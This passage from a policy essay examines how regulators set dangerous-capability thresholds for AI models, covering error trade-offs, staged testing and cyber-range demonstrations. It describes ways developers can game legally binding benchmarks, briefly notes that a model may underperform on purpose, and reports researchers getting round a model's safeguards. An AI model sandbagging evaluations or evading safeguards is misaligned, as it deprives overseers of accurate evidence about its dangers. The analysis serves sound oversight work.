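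Any rule built on these measures will sometimes be wrong, and the people who write it can choose which mistakes it makes more often.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose 20 models are ready for release and four of them could give dangerous help. A regulator has a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. On average, it flags 3.6 of the four dangerous models and 3.2 of the 16 safe ones, so almost half of the flagged models are safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous model gets through is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%.

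The regulator can trade one error for the other by moving the pass mark, the score at which the test flags a model. Suppose the mark is 60. Safe models average about 52 and dangerous ones about 73, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. These assumptions give the error rates above, and other marks would give these results:

| Pass mark | Dangerous models missed (of 4) | Safe models flagged (of 16) |
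|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 9.0 |
| 55 | 0.15 | 5.9 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 65 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 70 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Lowering the mark from 60 to 55 prevents 0.25 misses and adds 2.7 false alarms. This is worth doing if missing a dangerous model is at least 11 times as bad as flagging a safe one. Lowering it further to 50 is worth doing only if a miss is about 30 times as bad. Someone who thinks a miss could lead to a pandemic will easily accept either ratio, but even 11 could be too high for a model that might help with petty fraud.

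The two kinds of error affect different people. When the test flags a safe model, its developer has to add safeguards and delay release, and its users lose some of its help. For example, a student might be refused an answer to a harmless question about yeast genetics. When the test misses a dangerous model, the people at risk are the public, including those who have never used it. Companies that set their own thresholds therefore have a reason to set them high, while officials have a reason to set them low, because voters would blame them for a disaster but hardly notice a late product. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) warns that under the EU's AI Act, too broad a label could burden small firms disproportionately and too narrow a label could leave serious dangers unaddressed.

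A real regulator wouldn't know the error rates. Finding out that a test catches 90% of dangerous models requires a set of models known to be dangerous. Airports can check their scanners with dummy weapons, but evaluators have no models shown to have enabled beginners to make biological weapons, and nobody wants such models to exist. Evaluators could use results from uplift trials instead, but few exist and their margins of error are wide.

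### Ruling a capability in or out

In the example, a score below 50 is fairly good evidence that a model isn't dangerous, because only about 1% of dangerous models score that low. A score above 70 is good evidence of danger, since about 82% of the models that score that high are dangerous. But on average ten of the 20 models would score between 50 and 70, and about 15% of those would be dangerous. A score in that range doesn't settle whether a model has the capability, so a rule needs a default for these cases.

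METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for developers whose models are behind the leading ones. Under it, a developer publishes two sets of scores. "Early warning thresholds" are scores below which the developer is confident that a model lacks a dangerous capability. "Hazardous capability indicators" are its best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. If the developer can't find reasonably strong evidence that a model lacks the capability, it must add the safeguards that the capability would require, or halt development and deployment until it can.

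To rule a capability out, the template requires the developer to find a task that a model with the dangerous capability could almost certainly do, and then show that its own model can't do it. The developer must try as hard to get the model to succeed as an attacker with full access might, for instance by training it further on harmful tasks, connecting it to useful tools or running several copies as a team. To use baking as an analogy, a model that can't explain why a loaf failed to rise, even after a serious effort to get the answer out of it, probably can't coach a beginner. A committee and an outside organisation then decide whether the evidence is good enough.

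The default also affects how hard a company looks for dangerous capabilities. If a model counts as safe until someone finds a danger, a company gains by testing as little as possible. If it counts as dangerous until the company rules danger out, the company has to run the tests, but it still gains from a low score. An outsider therefore has to check how thoroughly the company tested, as well as the result.

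In 2025, leading AI companies could not determine whether some of their models were dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it applied stricter safeguards although it had not determined that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons. It had ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer do so. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

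Both companies applied safeguards that might prove unnecessary, though no law required them to. The burden was moderate, since the safeguards mainly affected a narrow range of biological requests and both products still went on sale. A company might be slower to admit that it can't rule out a danger if doing so meant withholding the model.

By late 2026 the companies had moved towards concluding that their models had dangerous capabilities. In its September system card, Anthropic no longer placed its leading model below the threshold for known weapons. OpenAI's clearest recent change is in cybersecurity. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" and tested its safeguards more heavily. It later concluded that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached that level.

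### Cheap tests first, costly trials last

Uplift trials are too expensive to run on every model. Most proposals therefore start with a compute threshold to select the models worth examining, then use cheap question sets to narrow the group, and leave uplift trials for last.

In METR's template, a developer can keep to the light measures as long as three things are true. Its models score below a chosen level on general benchmarks, such as mathematics and programming tests. They score far below human experts and leading models on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. And the developer hasn't specially trained them on chemical or biological data. If any of these stops being true, the full evaluation begins.

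The template leaves the pass marks blank but gives scores for comparison. Human experts get 79% on a multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, and OpenAI's o1-preview gets 73%. METR would set the mark significantly below such scores because simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for dangerous capabilities. The early stage is therefore meant to rule danger out, and exceeding the mark means only that a model needs further testing.

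The template also uses compute to decide when to repeat the full evaluation. A developer must repeat it for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated, and at least every six months regardless of compute. Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as extra operations. If training runs grow fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold a year, and a fourfold increase takes about five months. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year instead, a fourfold increase takes about seven months.

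Testing in stages can reduce false alarms without missing many more dangerous models. Suppose the 20 models first take the cheap test with its mark at 50. About 13 exceed it, including nearly all the dangerous ones and nine safe ones. Those 13 then go through an uplift trial that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The two stages miss an average of 0.44 dangerous models, about as many as the single test with its mark at 60, but flag only 0.9 safe models, compared with 3.2 for the single test. Seven developers also avoid a trial that could cost around $2 million.

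A compute filter at the start can undo this gain. A rule catches a dangerous model only if every stage does, so the stages' catch rates multiply. Suppose one of the four dangerous models owes its ability to unusually efficient training and falls below the compute threshold. The filter then catches 75% of dangerous models, and the whole rule catches 0.75 × 0.99 × 0.9, or 67%. It misses about 1.3 of the four, three times as many as before, and a better trial at the end would hardly help because the efficient model never reaches it. This is a realistic worry because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than the 10^26 threshold in the American laws.

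A staged rule therefore needs lenient early stages and another way to include models that the filter leaves out. METR's condition on chemical and biological data covers specialised models, and the European Commission can designate models below the compute threshold case by case.

### Either trigger or both

Vanschoren proposes a "dual trigger" for the EU, which would classify models by a combination of general capability and harmful tendencies. Capability benchmarks would measure the first, and safety benchmarks would measure how readily a model produces dangerous content or behaves dangerously. A capability score alone would miss a model that is mediocre in general but readily helps with a cyberattack.

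"Combination" could mean that a model needs to set off only one trigger or that it needs to set off both, and the difference is large. Suppose each trigger has the error rates of the original test, and the errors are independent:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed (of 4) | Safe models flagged (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Either of two triggers | 0.04 | 5.8 |
| Both triggers | 0.76 | 0.64 |

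Vanschoren's argument about mediocre but harmful models supports a rule in which either trigger is enough. The testing plan in the same study is closer to requiring both. In its first tier, every general-purpose model takes low-cost capability tests and some tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score low and raise no red flags are generally exempt from the second tier, which covers weapons and cyberattacks, unless they are designed for or used in a sensitive field. A model with excellent virology and modest mathematics could therefore go untested in virology. A short virology test in the first tier would fix this cheaply.

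Refusals can lower a model's score on both kinds of benchmark. When this happens, using two triggers helps less than the table suggests, because their errors are no longer independent.

### When a score has legal consequences

Most published scores come from tests where the result carried no legal penalty. Once a legal duty depends on the score, developers have a reason to change the score without changing how dangerous the model is.

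A developer could game the test by training a model on questions like the official ones until it refuses them or answers them badly, while it still answers similar questions from users. With a safety benchmark, the developer could teach the model to refuse the published prompts and little else. AI Luminate, an open-source safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, uses both public and private prompts to make this harder. If a model gave dangerous answers to 2% of the public prompts and 12% of comparable private ones, its developer would need to explain the difference.

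A developer can also gain by choosing the evaluator. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60, a model's true score is 62, and the test has a margin of error of 6 points, roughly that of the full virology test. One evaluation has about a 25% chance of giving a score below 60. If the developer hires three evaluators who use different questions and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to 58%, without anyone lying. A law could have the regulator assign the evaluator, just as drivers don't choose their own breathalyser, and require the developer to disclose every result.

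A model may also score below its ability because its developer trained it to or because it holds back on its own. A low score is therefore weaker evidence when the developer or the model would benefit from it.

Vanschoren wants standard test procedures, with public authorities helping to define and oversee the benchmarks. An expert group would keep replacing old benchmarks, and the study suggests reviewing the thresholds about every six months. Frequent changes make it harder to train a model to the test, but they also make it harder for a company to know which rules will apply to a model it is still training. A legislature could put the procedure in the statute and let an agency set the threshold figures, so that updating them wouldn't require a new law.

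### Demonstrating the ability directly

An evaluator can sometimes have the model do the dangerous task in a safe setting instead of measuring a proxy. For hacking, that setting is a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for attack exercises. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

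The institute's earlier ranges had a weak path built in for models to find. This one had none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, reviewed the design. OpenAI's models then produced these results:

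| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If a model succeeds 12 times out of 12, its true success rate on this network is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. The model broke into a network, so no one has to infer from a question set that it could. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, none of which AISI had seen before in its ranges. Counting the hacking facts a model knows would have captured little of this.

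Once the range existed, testing was also quick. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November. Twelve runs at the median cost come to about $2,000 in model usage, a tiny fraction of what Active Site's laboratory trial cost.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test doesn't show what the public versions would do, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than a typical company's and had no security team on duty. A configuration error also gave the models access to more internal resources than AISI intended, though neither model obtained login credentials.

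Results from other tests are more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. It did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels don't match how difficult the challenges were for this model. Both results can fit OpenAI's definition of Critical, which a model can meet in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real systems, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI's range is evidence mainly about the second, and Irregular's Elite challenges seem closer to the first.

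A demonstration is much better at ruling a capability in than at ruling it out. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy show that it couldn't break into that network with the set-up AISI gave it, but it might still have broken into a network with weaker defences. A pass-or-fail range also gives little warning before a model passes. AISI's easier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, so it can measure partial progress. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. AISI could also report that it completed 22 steps on average and that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was solving the hardest range every time, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

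Evaluators can test hacking on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can break into without doing harm. Biology has no equivalent, because a weapon made in a test would be a real weapon, so evaluators have to use harmless stand-ins. Direct demonstration therefore suits hacking, and perhaps AI research, better than it suits the threats that led companies to adopt thresholds for biology.

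### Leaving the decision to officials

A government can also act without publishing its measure. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave senior officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. The process would also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

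On 12 June, ahead of that deadline, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites public reports that the order followed a warning from an American company. Researchers had apparently found a way around the models' safeguards and gained access to abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

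On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The same day, another developer said it was releasing its new models, at the government's request, to a small group of partners first. The department withdrew the controls on Anthropic on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, as the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports.

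The models' knowledge presumably changed little, if at all, in those 18 days. A count of that knowledge, or of their training compute, would have been about the same when the government restricted the models as when it lifted the restrictions. The officials were responding to how easily someone could access the models' abilities, which none of the five measures in the table captures.

Discretion has some advantages. Officials could act within days on a danger that no existing rule described, and they could look at the particular method of getting around the safeguards. A developer also can't train a model to pass a test that doesn't exist or that the developer has never seen.

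But a decision with no published standard doesn't meet most of the requirements for a legal measure. It has no unit, and nobody can tell whether officials would treat another company's model the same way. Anthropic said that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, in the online law and national security journal Just Security, found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. The government hadn't published the order, its reasons or its legal basis, and some observers suspected that it was targeting the company, which outsiders had no way to check. Companies can also manipulate discretionary decisions in a different way, by lobbying officials or complaining about a rival when they can't influence a score.

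An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown notes that the department had long held that using software remotely isn't an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give it authority over remote access. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a second suit, filed in September by the non-profit Protect Democracy, for information about the framework the White House could use to review models. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models it covers among the things the public doesn't know.

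*AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the executive order for relying on broad executive discretion and seeking to avoid ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and gives reasons that a court can review. That process is slow, and a public cyber benchmark might help developers tailor their training to it. As a compromise, the agency could publish the kind of test, the pass mark and the error rates but keep the questions secret, letting a judge and the affected company's experts see them under a confidentiality order.

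Mayer Brown suggests that once the department has identified the technical parameters that concern it, it could publish an export control based on them, so that every developer would know which thresholds matter. To write the control, officials would have to choose what to measure and decide how many misses and false alarms to accept.
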